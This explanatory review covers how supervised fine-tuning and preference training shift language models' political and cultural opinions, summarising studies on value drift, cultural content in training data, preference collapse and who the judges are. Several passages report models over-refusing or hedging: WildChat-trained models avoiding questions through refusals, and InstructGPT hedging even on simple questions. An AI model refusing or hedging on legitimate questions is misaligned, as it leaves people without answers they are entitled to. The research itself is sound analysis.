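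*Imprinting* (2026) argues that distillation can shift a student model's behaviour. Its teachers had different attitudes to harm and answered science and mathematics questions. Students might have learned something from differences in their teachers' mistakes. To guard against this, the researchers kept only the questions that every teacher had answered correctly at least once, and trained each student on one teacher's correct answers to those questions. The data contained no harmful requests or refusals, so filtering out objectionable examples would have removed nothing.

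Researchers at Google DeepMind report that filtering out supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples with an undesirable property works surprisingly poorly. They examined three traits, including negative emotion and confusion about the date, that appeared in a version of Gemini trained only with SFT but not in other models. These traits aren't political opinions, but the results suggest that developers can't keep an earlier chatbot's politics out of a new model just by deleting that chatbot's political answers from the training data.

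### Following opinions through training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' opinions throughout post-training. They took their test questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people from 75 countries, and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, religion and the death penalty. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

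The researchers saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. Each checkpoint generated five answers to each of the 550 questions, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Averaging these classifications gives the share of each stance on each topic. Open answers avoid the problems base models have with lettered options. GPT-4o's classifications seem reliable, since two of the authors agreed with them in 92% of 100 cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's matched them in 93% of 25,000.

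Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, separately on WildChat and on Alpaca. For the smallest Llama model, training on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training on Alpaca raised that share by only 1 point but raised the share of answers supporting immigration by 15 points. The other topics and models showed a similar pattern, with more neutral answers after WildChat and more supportive ones after Alpaca.

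The WildChat model's neutral share was close to its peak after 9% of training. The researchers saved their first checkpoint at roughly that point, after 500 steps of 128 examples each, so the change may have happened earlier. But the model had already seen 64,000 examples by then, so this is not evidence that a few thousand would have been enough.

The changes matched the stances in the training data. Bhatia and colleagues searched both datasets for examples similar to their test questions and had GPT-4o classify these as well. In WildChat, 72.3% were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. In a sample of 500 of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals, which GPT-3.5 was known for, and 38% were balanced answers. A model trained on these examples may therefore seem impartial about immigration when it has mainly learned to avoid the question.

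The Alpaca result is also ambiguous. The model's support for immigration could reflect liberal values, but Bhatia and colleagues note that synthetic data tends to make models agreeable. A model that endorsed whatever topic came up would look liberal on immigration and conservative on the death penalty.

The results of later training make this unlikely for at least one Alpaca-trained model. In one run its opposition to the death penalty fell by 36 points, and in another its neutrality fell by 39 points. It must have had at least that much of each to begin with, which leaves at most 25% for support. So it opposed the death penalty more often than it supported it. (The paper gives identical figures for a Llama model and a Qwen model, probably by mistake, so it is unclear which of the two they describe.)

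The test doesn't compare the models with the people of any country, so it can show that models became more neutral or more supportive of immigration, but not that they became more American. The researchers also tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and only in English, so they could not tell whether English examples had changed the models' answers in Arabic or Hindi. Both datasets contain answers from older chatbots, and newer synthetic data may have different slants.

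Some evidence suggests that SFT matters just as much in large commercial models. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), the same team at Google DeepMind reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from its initial training and SFT combined, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team was surprised by the result and warns against assuming that it holds for other companies' models. The result also concerns safety-relevant properties, which are different from opinions on abortion or immigration.

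Initial training also contributes to a model's values. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that, for three families of open models, the initial training data contained 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically slanted content as the post-training data. On eight policy issues, the slant correlated strongly with the stances of most of the base models. Bhatia and colleagues did not study this stage, and SFT may often strengthen a leaning that the base model already had. But this can't entirely explain the effect of SFT, since the same Llama base model moved in different directions when trained on WildChat and on Alpaca.

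### Why later training often leaves these opinions alone

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained their models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two popular collections of ranked answers. They used three methods of preference training: DPO, a simpler variant of it called SimPO, and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used for RLHF. They conclude that preference training changed the models' opinions very little, but their UltraFeedback figures include some fairly large changes.

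| Change in support, in percentage points | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate action | +20 | +1 | +27 |

SimPO increased support for immigration by 18 points, more than the 15 points Alpaca added during SFT. It seems inconsistent to treat the Alpaca change as evidence that SFT strongly affects opinions but the SimPO change as minimal. DPO's small figures also don't reflect all of the change, since the share of answers opposing immigration rose by 10 points as neutral answers became rarer. Still, all of these changes are smaller than the 38-point shift toward neutrality during SFT on WildChat.

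Bhatia and colleagues attribute the weak effect to the similar stances of the ranked answers. In preference training, a model learns from the difference between a chosen answer and a rejected one. If both support immigration but the chosen one is clearer, training teaches the model to write more clearly but not to change its position. In most pairs from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the two answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in style, such as length or tone.

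To test this explanation, the researchers made a dataset in which the answers did disagree. They had a Qwen model answer 9,453 prompts twice, once supporting a position and once opposing it. They then trained models with the supportive answers as the chosen ones, and again with the opposing answers chosen.

DPO now had a large effect on the smallest Llama model, which was mostly neutral after training on WildChat. Depending on which answers the researchers had marked as better, support for immigration rose by 53 points or opposition to it rose by 46. On abortion, the model moved 84 points toward support or 90 points toward opposition. SimPO had a smaller effect, raising support for immigration by 15 points.

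PPO hardly changed the opinion this model expressed on immigration. PPO includes a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model, and the researchers found larger changes when they weakened it. But PPO had a large effect on an Alpaca-trained model, whose expressed support for gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights fell by 53 points when the researchers rewarded opposing answers. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that PPO largely preserves the values learned during SFT.

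The opinions a model learns in SFT tend to last because the usual preference data provides little training signal to change them. But if a company's judges consistently preferred answers with a particular political slant, preference training could change those opinions, whether or not the company intended it.

### What the examples leave out

SFT examples that express no objectionable opinions may still contain very little about how people live in most of the world. To investigate this, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues at the AI company Cohere audited the data for *The Culture Funnel* (2026), tagging 5.6 million items from ten datasets. The datasets covered initial training, post-training, model testing and real conversations.

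A simple program identified each item's language, and Cohere's Command A model tagged the item's subject, its task, any place the content depended on, and whether it was cultural. An item counted as cultural if it involved, for example, a country's customs, a community's moral attitudes, a stereotype, or how to behave in a particular setting. "Write a formal email to my boss in Korea" counted because the right tone depends on Korean workplace norms, but "Talk in Korean" and "Tell me about Mount Everest" did not.

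| Dataset | Type of data | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Initial training | 65% |
| Dolci Instruct | SFT | 12% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 18% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | SFT, written by an international community | 68% |
| PRISM | Preference training, written by an international community | 50% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with chatbots | 24% |

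Sahu and colleagues call this decline a "culture funnel". Cultural content is much rarer in the standard post-training datasets than in CulturaX, a collection of web pages, and it almost disappears from the reasoning data. They write that the share of cultural content falls again between SFT and preference training, but in their figures it rises from 12% to 18%.

The comparison with CulturaX probably exaggerates the decline. The researchers tagged whole web pages but only the requests in the post-training data, and a long page has more room to mention a festival or a local custom than a short request does. They also sampled 100,000 English pages and 10,000 from each of the other languages, which makes their sample far more multilingual than the full collection.

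ShareLM is a fairer comparison because in both datasets the researchers tagged only what users wrote. About 24% of ShareLM requests had cultural content, twice the share in Dolci. The true gap is probably larger, since the researchers did not audit parts of Dolci that involve programming and using software tools.

Sahu and colleagues attribute much of the decline to the emphasis on mathematics, code and science in post-training. Mathematics makes up 42% of the Dolci items they tagged and less than 0.1% of the CulturaX ones. But the mix of subjects explains only part of the difference. If Dolci had CulturaX's mix but kept its own share of cultural requests within each subject, about 26% of it would be cultural, still far below 65%. The cultural share also falls within subjects, for example from 30% of medical material in CulturaX to 6% in Dolci. Adding more history and literature would therefore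 not restore the original share, although some of the remaining gap may come from comparing whole pages with short requests.

The tags are also rather uncertain. Sahu and colleagues had three native speakers tag 100 items in each of several languages, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The speakers' agreement with each other about cultural content ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean. The model's agreement with their majority tag ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. Errors of this size matter more for the gap between 12% and 18% than for the much larger gap between 65% and 12%.

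A more basic problem is that the audit measures what requests are about, not the values that the answers express. A user might ask when young people should move out of their parents' home without mentioning a country. The request might not count as cultural, yet an answer that recommends leaving at 18 reflects a particular culture's expectations. Post-training data could therefore contain few cultural topics and still teach one culture's values thoroughly. The funnel shows that models have few opportunities to learn about other ways of life during post-training, but not that this training makes them forget what they learned earlier. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much the models forget.

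### What more languages would add

Including more languages widens the data's geographical range but does little to raise its share of cultural content. Sahu and colleagues started with the English part of each dataset and added the other languages one at a time, from largest to smallest. The number of places represented kept growing, but the share of cultural content soon levelled off.

How developers obtain the text in other languages also matters. Translating an English mathematics problem into Swahili adds Swahili to the dataset but nothing about life in Tanzania. The Aya Dataset has a high cultural share because people around the world wrote it themselves.

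Even original text in a language represents some of its speakers much better than others. Among the Portuguese items in CulturaX with both cultural content and an identifiable place, 74% concern Brazil and 11% Portugal. Among the Arabic items, Egypt is the most common place at 19%, followed by Saudi Arabia at 11% and Morocco at 6%. Across all languages, India is the most common place, and the 50 most common places include only one country each from Africa, South America and North America. A model trained on such data may answer questions about Egypt well and questions about Mauritania poorly, even if it writes Arabic well.

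Sahu and colleagues also tested whether their tags could help a model learn more from the cultural material already in the data. They released the tagged data as CultureMarkers and used tags of the same kind to train Cohere's small multilingual model Tiny Aya in two ways. In the first, they took a version that had already gone through SFT and trained it further on only the examples tagged as cultural. Its score on NormAd, a test of what is socially acceptable in different countries, rose by just 0.2 points, while its mathematics score fell by 5 points.

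In the second, they trained the base model on all the examples, with the tags attached to the requests and answers as labels. Compared with training on the same examples without labels, this improved the NormAd score by 8 points and the score on BBQ, a test of stereotyping, by 6. Cohere Labs' summary of *The Culture Funnel* (2026) reports these gains but omits a 1-point fall on BLEnD, which tests everyday knowledge about different cultures. Each figure comes from a single run. The improvement on NormAd is clear, but it shows only that the model became better at judging other people's norms, and the model might still recommend American ones when nobody mentions a country.

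### Can developers predict the change?

If SFT examples can change opinions they never mention, reading the examples is not a reliable way to predict what a model will learn. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tried to predict this from both the data and the model as it was before training.

The researchers first measured how the values expressed by the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 changed at each stage of training. They used 43,960 requests that each involve a choice between two of 265 values, such as playfulness or sensitivity about mental health. A language model scored how strongly each answer favoured either value, and the researchers used the scores to rank the values, much as chess players are ranked from their games against each other.

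The ranking changed most during SFT and DPO, and hardly at all during the final reinforcement learning. SFT strengthened values related to safety, and DPO then weakened them. Preference training had a larger effect here than Bhatia and colleagues found, although the two studies measured different things. The results may differ because OLMo's DPO data contains larger differences in values than UltraFeedback does, or because preference training affects a model's caution more easily than its opinions on immigration.

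Refusals complicate the ranking because, for some values, the highest-scoring answer was usually a refusal. A model that refuses many requests will therefore seem to prioritize all of those values. For many leading models, a value's rank correlated strongly with how often its top answers were refusals. The correlation was positive for Anthropic's Claude models and negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The researchers therefore built a second test with requests and sample answers that did not involve refusing.

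To predict the changes, the researchers represented each value as a direction among the model's internal states and measured how far, on average, the training examples pointed in that direction. For SFT, they compared the example answer with the model's own answer, and for DPO, they compared the chosen answer with the rejected one. They also tried two other methods, one using how each example would push the model's internal states during training and the other using only the meaning of the text.

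The predicted and actual changes usually correlated positively, and 1% of the examples gave almost the same predictions as the full dataset. This suggests that a dataset's values are spread throughout it and do not depend on a few striking examples. But many values change together as a model becomes more or less cautious, so a method that detects only this general tendency can appear to predict many separate changes. The methods also failed on some datasets and could not predict the size of a change. The researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive" and suspect that their approximations were too simple.

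Comparing chosen answers with rejected ones can wrongly predict how training will change a model. In one of the failures, the researchers trained OLMo with DPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where the chosen answers are safer than the rejected ones. They expected the model to become safer, but it became less safe because even the chosen answers were much less safe than what OLMo would have written by itself.

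## How preference training turns a majority view into nearly every answer

SFT teaches a model to reproduce the mix of answers in its examples, while preference training turns judges' choices into scores and trains the model to score as highly as it can. If 60% of judges prefer one answer to another, that answer gets the higher score, so the model gets a higher average score by giving it every time than by giving it 60% of the time.

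### From comparisons to rewards

Preference training starts with judges comparing several answers to the same request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. The judges ranked four to nine answers at a time, so a single request could produce as many as 36 pairwise comparisons.

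The reward model then has to turn these comparisons into scores. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r is the reward. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, since adding 5 to both changes nothing. If a share p of judges prefers A, the difference is ln(p / (1 − p)). For a 60% majority this is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, and for an 80% majority it is about 1.386.

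A perfect reward model preserves a 60–40 split exactly, so this step does not exaggerate the majority. The exaggeration comes from how developers use the rewards afterward.

### The formula for the trained model

Developers next adjust the model so that its answers earn a high reward on average, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They add the penalty because the reward model is only reliable for answers like those it has seen, and without it the model might drift toward strange text that happens to score well. The quantity that training maximizes is

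average reward − β × KL,

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the starting ones. It is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the answers the model now gives. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used to derive DPO:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

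Here x is the request and y is an answer. The starting model, usually the SFT version, gives that answer with probability π₀(y | x), and the trained model gives it with probability π(y | x). The answer's reward is r(x, y), and β is the weight of the penalty. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is the same for every answer to a request, so the new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β). In theory, DPO leads to the same result.

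With only two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by the judges' odds, p / (1 − p), raised to the power 1/β. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), so the exponent is between 10 and 100. If 80% of judges prefer an answer, their odds are 4 to 1, and at β = 0.1 training multiplies the model's odds by 4 to the 10th power, or about a million. A model that started with even odds would then give that answer 99.9999% of the time.

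Small majorities are more sensitive to β. A 51–49 split among the judges becomes roughly 60–40 in the model's answers when β is 0.1, but 98–2 when β is 0.01. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that with no penalty, the model gives only the majority's answer, even if the majority is just 51%. They call the disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse".

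### Two languages and one reward

Suppose that 60% of judges in the abortion example prefer "yes", and that the reward model scores "yes" 0.405 higher than "no" in both languages.

| | Yes in Swedish | Yes in Arabic | Cross-language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| After training with β = 1 | 85.7% | 27.3% | 58 points |
| After training with β = 0.1 | 99.6% | 93.5% | 6 points |
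| β = 0.1, but 60% of judges prefer no in Arabic | 99.6% | 0.4% | 99 points |

With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a yes by 1.5 to the 10th power, which is about 58. In Swedish the odds go from 4 to about 231, and in Arabic from 0.25 to about 14. All three kinds of flattening happen at once. The average chance of a yes rises from 50% to almost 97%, the gap between the languages nearly closes, and the spread falls from 0.4 in both languages to 0.07 in Swedish and 0.25 in Arabic.

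Some difference between the languages remains, though. The odds of a yes are still 16 times higher in Swedish than in Arabic, as they were before training. The model now answers no about once in 230 times in Swedish and once in 15 in Arabic, so a user who asks only a few times would hardly notice the difference.

The last row of the table shows that the gap closes because the reward is the same in both languages. If Arabic answers had their own judges, who leaned 60–40 toward no, the same training would push the answers in the two languages almost as far apart as possible, while still removing nearly all the disagreement within each language. Preference training with a small β always reduces variety within a language when the judges lean the way the model already does, but it makes answers alike across languages only if the rewards are alike.

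### How far real training follows the formula

The formula describes the end point of perfect training, and developers often stop before reaching it. Xiao and colleagues say that OpenAI appears to stop early, judging by what it has published. Stopping early leaves the model somewhere between its starting point and the end point, which is still lopsided.

Another difference is that judges compare whole answers, which vary in length, tone and accuracy as well as in opinion. The 0.405 in the example applies only if the two answers take opposite sides and are otherwise equally good. Pairs that take opposite sides are uncommon in the usual preference data, which helps explain why Bhatia and colleagues often found little change in opinions after SFT.

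Rewards may also differ between languages for no good reason. A reward model trained almost entirely on English comparisons has to predict how judges would rate Arabic answers, and its predictions could be noisy or wrong. DPO has a related weakness. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of these methods, notes that DPO's implicit reward is unreliable for answers to which the starting model gave a very low probability.

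Finally, the formula treats all disagreement alike, whatever its cause. In HH-RLHF, one of the collections that Bhatia and colleagues used, judges contradict each other 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues cite work that attributes much of this to random error. If 60% of judges notice a mistake and the rest read carelessly, a model that avoids the mistake 99% of the time is better than one that avoids it 60% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues similarly argue that a model should learn that half of people believe a misconception, but shouldn't repeat it in half its answers. These are good reasons to sharpen answers to factual questions, but not to moral questions such as whether abortion can be justified. The formula sharpens both because it doesn't distinguish moral disagreement from carelessness.

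Real models do give very lopsided answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers gave models prompts that called for an even spread across several options, and more than 94% of the responses were the same option. In some cases, the odds in favour of one option were over a million to one (a lead of more than 14 units on a logarithmic scale). The formula predicts about the same odds from an 80% majority and a β of 0.1. But the match may be a coincidence, since the researchers attribute the effect to instruction-focused post-training in general, which includes SFT.

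Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral model with DPO on HH-RLHF and had it write 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The model kept using the same name for the doctor, the same gender and the same family relationship. The judges are unlikely to have cared much about any of these details, so weak preferences, or just the starting model's habits, must have been enough to cause the repetition.

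The collapse isn't universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on some datasets, some models' outputs are more varied than the human ones they should match.

### Does the penalty protect variety or destroy it?

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty preserves variety. Rafailov and colleagues write that it helps maintain variety and prevents the model from always giving a single high-scoring answer. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise describes it as the common way to keep some of the starting model's variety. Slocum and colleagues, however, blame the penalty for the loss of variety.

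These positions are compatible. For any given reward, a model trained with the penalty keeps more variety than one trained without it, and a larger β preserves even more. The complaint is that β controls two things at once, because the KL divergence can be split into a part that keeps the model close to the starting model and a part that rewards variety itself. Developers who want the judges to have a strong influence have to lower β, which also lowers the reward for variety. When Ouyang and colleagues instead raised β for InstructGPT, the model's reward fell significantly.

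Slocum and colleagues propose giving the two parts separate weights. If the variety part has weight 1 and the other part keeps its weight of 0.1, the model in the running example would answer yes 63% of the time in Swedish and 57% in Arabic. Both figures are close to the judges' 60%, so the model's answers still reflect the disagreement among the judges. But the two languages still differ by only 7 points.

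Xiao and colleagues go further and argue that a model should exactly match the preferences recorded by the reward model. They regard the starting model's influence as a bias and show that it persists even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. With β at 1, for instance, the judges' 60–40 split turned into 86% yes in Swedish and 27% in Arabic. By their standard, both figures should be 60%.

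That is reasonable if the judges represent the people who will use the model. If they don't, the "bias" is the only thing keeping the Arabic answers close to Arabic speakers' opinions, and removing it would completely close the gap between the Arabic answers and those in other languages. A method can therefore be fair to the judges and still erase the differences between languages.

### Who the judges are

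Ouyang and colleagues were unusually open about who their judges were. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. It chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they recognized sensitive content and how often they agreed with OpenAI's researchers. More than 96% of the training data was in English, and contractors sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they couldn't speak. An earlier OpenAI project had a similar slant. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the 21 judges who answered a demographic survey came from a range of backgrounds but were more likely to be white and American.

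The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. A second group that had not taken the screening test agreed with each other 77% of the time, so the screening alone doesn't explain the agreement. Reward models trained on the choices of four fifths of the contractors predicted the remaining fifth's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they had learned from. InstructGPT therefore wasn't fitted to the quirks of a few individuals. But all the contractors came through the same two companies, so we can't conclude that people in Cairo or Lagos would have made the same choices.

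The judges also followed OpenAI's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the guidelines and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, so they say they were training the model on their own preferences too. For example, they told the judges to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged even on simple questions. The requests came from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had picked from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The researchers explicitly deny that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

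The pool of people who can give feedback has grown since InstructGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which examines whose culture and values this training reflects, reports that users in 193 countries could rate OpenAI's answers by January 2024. Ratings from all those countries may not influence the model equally, though. Public datasets are no more representative. HH-RLHF, for example, contains 169,352 comparisons, all in English, from 115 judges.

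Developers also increasingly use a language model as the judge. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The judging model receives a text that describes the task, lists the candidate answers, and stops where the verdict should come. The model then continues the text with its choice. They cite one estimate that this costs a tenth as much as using human judges.

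Written rules can guide such a judge. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, one instruction is to choose the less harmful answer, the one more likely to come from "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person". Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that these virtues can conflict and that people interpret them differently. A polite answer to a question about leaving one's religion, for instance, might look very different in Stockholm and in Riyadh. The rule doesn't settle which answer is better, so the judging model's choice depends on its own training. Human judges may have just as much room for interpretation. When Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, it mostly left its workers to decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, though 115 people will at least interpret the words differently.

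A single AI judge that has already gone through preference training might pick the same side in 99 out of 100 comparisons where people would split 60–40. The reward difference would then be 4.6 instead of 0.405, and the next model would be trained on nearly unanimous judgments. It would also pick up the judge's other leanings. Ryan and colleagues, for instance, found that the public reward model Starling scored otherwise identical answers differently depending on the country they named.

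### What happens when developers pool opposed judges

In the formula, the reward r(x, y) depends on the request and the answer but not on who judged it. If two groups of judges want opposite answers to the same request, the reward model can only learn one compromise score for each answer.

Suppose nine in ten judges come from a population where 80% prefer yes, and one in ten from a population where 20% do. Together, 74% prefer yes. With β at 0.1 and the same reward in both languages, the trained model answers yes more than 99.9% of the time in both Swedish and Arabic. Including the second group's honest judgments only lowers the majority from 80% to 74%, and sharpening far outweighs that reduction.

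Recruiting the two groups in equal numbers makes the pooled preference 50–50. The reward difference is then zero, so training leaves the model's answers to this question unchanged instead of moving them toward a mixture of the two views. If the balance shifts to 55–45, a model that started with even odds gives the majority's answer 88% of the time. A more representative panel can therefore change which view dominates without giving the other view a share of the answers.

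The reward model could learn separate rewards for Arabic requests if enough Arabic speakers judged Arabic answers, since the request is part of its input. But with training data that is 96% English, it would have few Arabic examples to learn from. Separate rewards by language also wouldn't help minorities who share a language with the majority, such as religious conservatives in Sweden.

Developers may not know that their labellers disagree. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. A reward model can still learn a 60–40 split from many similar questions, but a single label doesn't show whether other labellers would have disagreed. The researchers add that averaging labellers' preferences may be the wrong approach, and suggest giving more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group.

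### Views that no candidate expresses

Even a perfectly representative panel can only choose among the answers it is shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study led by researchers at Meta, tested how much this limit matters. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and each participant saw 20 of them in a local language.

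Participants chose among four answers to each request. One was Llama 3.3 70B's default answer. The researchers prepared the other three, two taking opposite positions on a dimension of values and one balanced. For most requests, this dimension was one of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map, traditional versus secular-rational values or survival versus self-expression values. The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged the scores to place each person on the map.

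People's scores varied widely in all five countries. Most were near the balanced middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four corners. The researchers had 21 language models answer the same requests freely in English and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. Almost all the models' scores were in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, a region that contained only 41% of the human scores.

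The comparison probably overstates how varied people are. Each person's position on an axis depends on only about seven choices, if the requests were split evenly between the two axes, so somebody who chose at random could easily land in any corner. The models' positions vary less by chance because they are averages over all the requests. But random choices would scatter people around the middle, so chance can't explain why all 21 models ended up on the same side of it.

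The models' uniformity matters for preference training because the models also write the answers that judges compare. When the researchers drew four answers from the same model, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that expressed survival values. Elsewhere the paper says that such answers were missing from 60% to 80% of sets, which doesn't quite fit the 15% figure. Making the model's choice of words more random did not reliably help.

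In one of the paper's examples, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want an answer that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If all four candidate answers are secular, a religious person judging them can only pick the best secular answer, and the reward model learns nothing about the preference for a religious one.

To test the consequences, the researchers took requests from PRISM and had GPT-4o act as a judge who always favoured answers expressing one kind of value, such as traditional values. They tried to teach this preference to two Llama models through prompting with examples, SFT, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning. When the judge chose between candidate answers from ordinary sampling, the fine-tuned models expressed the value little more often than the originals, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. When the candidates were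 deliberately varied, the fine-tuned models' answers beat the originals' on that value in around 70–90% of comparisons. These figures may overstate the method's effect because GPT-4o both picked the preferred answers and scored the results, but the two conditions used the same judge and differed only in their candidates.

The formula can make rare answers common, so it isn't the source of this failure. If the starting model expresses a view once in a thousand answers and 80% of judges prefer it, the formula with a β of 0.1 raises that view to 99.9% of answers. But the reward model can't learn this preference from comparisons in which the view never appears. The view's absence also means that the candidates had lost variety before any judge saw them, so preference training may often preserve existing narrowness instead of causing it.

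To get varied candidates, the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with an answer expressing traditional values from 15% to 60%, and the share with one expressing survival values from 30% to 53%. They then used this method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Judges | Not in English |
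|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 115 | 0% |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 66% |

At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests in Community Alignment, so researchers can see where judges disagree instead of inferring it from single verdicts. For 44% of the comparisons, judges also explained their choice. But the judges come from the same five countries as the survey, which leaves out the Arab world, sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia. Even with this better data, a developer who pooled all the verdicts into a single reward would still turn a majority view into nearly every answer.

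### Why judges favour familiar text

Judges can narrow a model's answers even when they don't prefer one view over another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer text that sounds familiar. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after seeing them often and more readily believe statements that are easy to read.

The researchers tested whether raters favor predictable answers using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings and measured how predictable each answer was to two base models. The more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. An answer's chance of getting the higher rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in predictability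 between it and the other answer went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

A second test compared five base models with the verdicts in four preference datasets. The models gave the winning answer the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, since the winning answers may have been both better and more predictable. But GPT-4 was the judge in one of the datasets, so using AI judges doesn't seem to avoid the problem.

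To see what such a bias does, Zhang and colleagues add α × ln π₀(y | x) to the reward, where α is the strength of the preference for familiar text. The formula for the trained model then becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y) / β),

where r_true is the reward without the bias. Training now sharpens the starting model's own habits, even among answers that judges consider equally good. A better reward model doesn't help, because the bias is in the verdicts it learns from. More verdicts with the same bias don't help either.

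The size of the effect is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues estimate α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, which would sharpen the distribution a great deal. But they estimated α from the average predictability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the same estimate would give an exponent of only about 1.06.

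In the running example, the bias would widen the gap between languages. If the judges don't care whether the answer is yes or no, and the exponent is in fact 6.7, yes rises from 80% to 99.99% in Swedish and falls from 20% to 0.01% in Arabic. The model then almost always gives the most common answer in each language, and the gap grows from 60 points to almost 100. The bias would close the gap only if the judges favoured what sounds familiar in English, whatever language the answer is in. That could happen if the reward model learned almost entirely from English comparisons, but Zhang and colleagues measured how predictable the text was, not which opinions it expressed, so their results don't show whether it does.

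## Which way the average answer moves

The mechanics of SFT and preference training don't favour a particular culture, so researchers have to test models before and after post-training to find out whether it makes their answers more American and more liberal. They need to test for each separately, because a model could change in one way without the other. Americans are more religious than Germans on average, so a model could become more American without becoming more liberal. A model that agreed with the most committed Democrats on everything would be very liberal but not much like the average American.

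### Closer to Americans than to whom?

In 2024, Ryan and colleagues compared nine language models, all of them now old, with the people of seven countries. Two were base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Four were chat models built from these: Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2, Zephyr and Starling. The other three were the SFT versions of Tülu 2, Zephyr and Starling.

The researchers used their 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to calculate how similar each model's answers were to each country's, then compared the United States with each of the other six countries. The table shows how many percentage points closer Llama 2's answers were to Americans' answers than to those of people in three of those six countries.

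| US lead over | Llama 2 (base) | Llama 2 Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 | +4.2 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 | +1.7 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 | +6.0 |

The other chat models followed a similar pattern. Both base models were closer to Nigerians than to Americans, while all four chat models were closer to Americans. But post-training did not significantly change how much closer the models were to Americans than to Germans or Australians, and it made little difference for Brazilians either. Post-training therefore moved the models toward a group of countries that includes the United States, but there is no evidence here that it favored the United States within that group.

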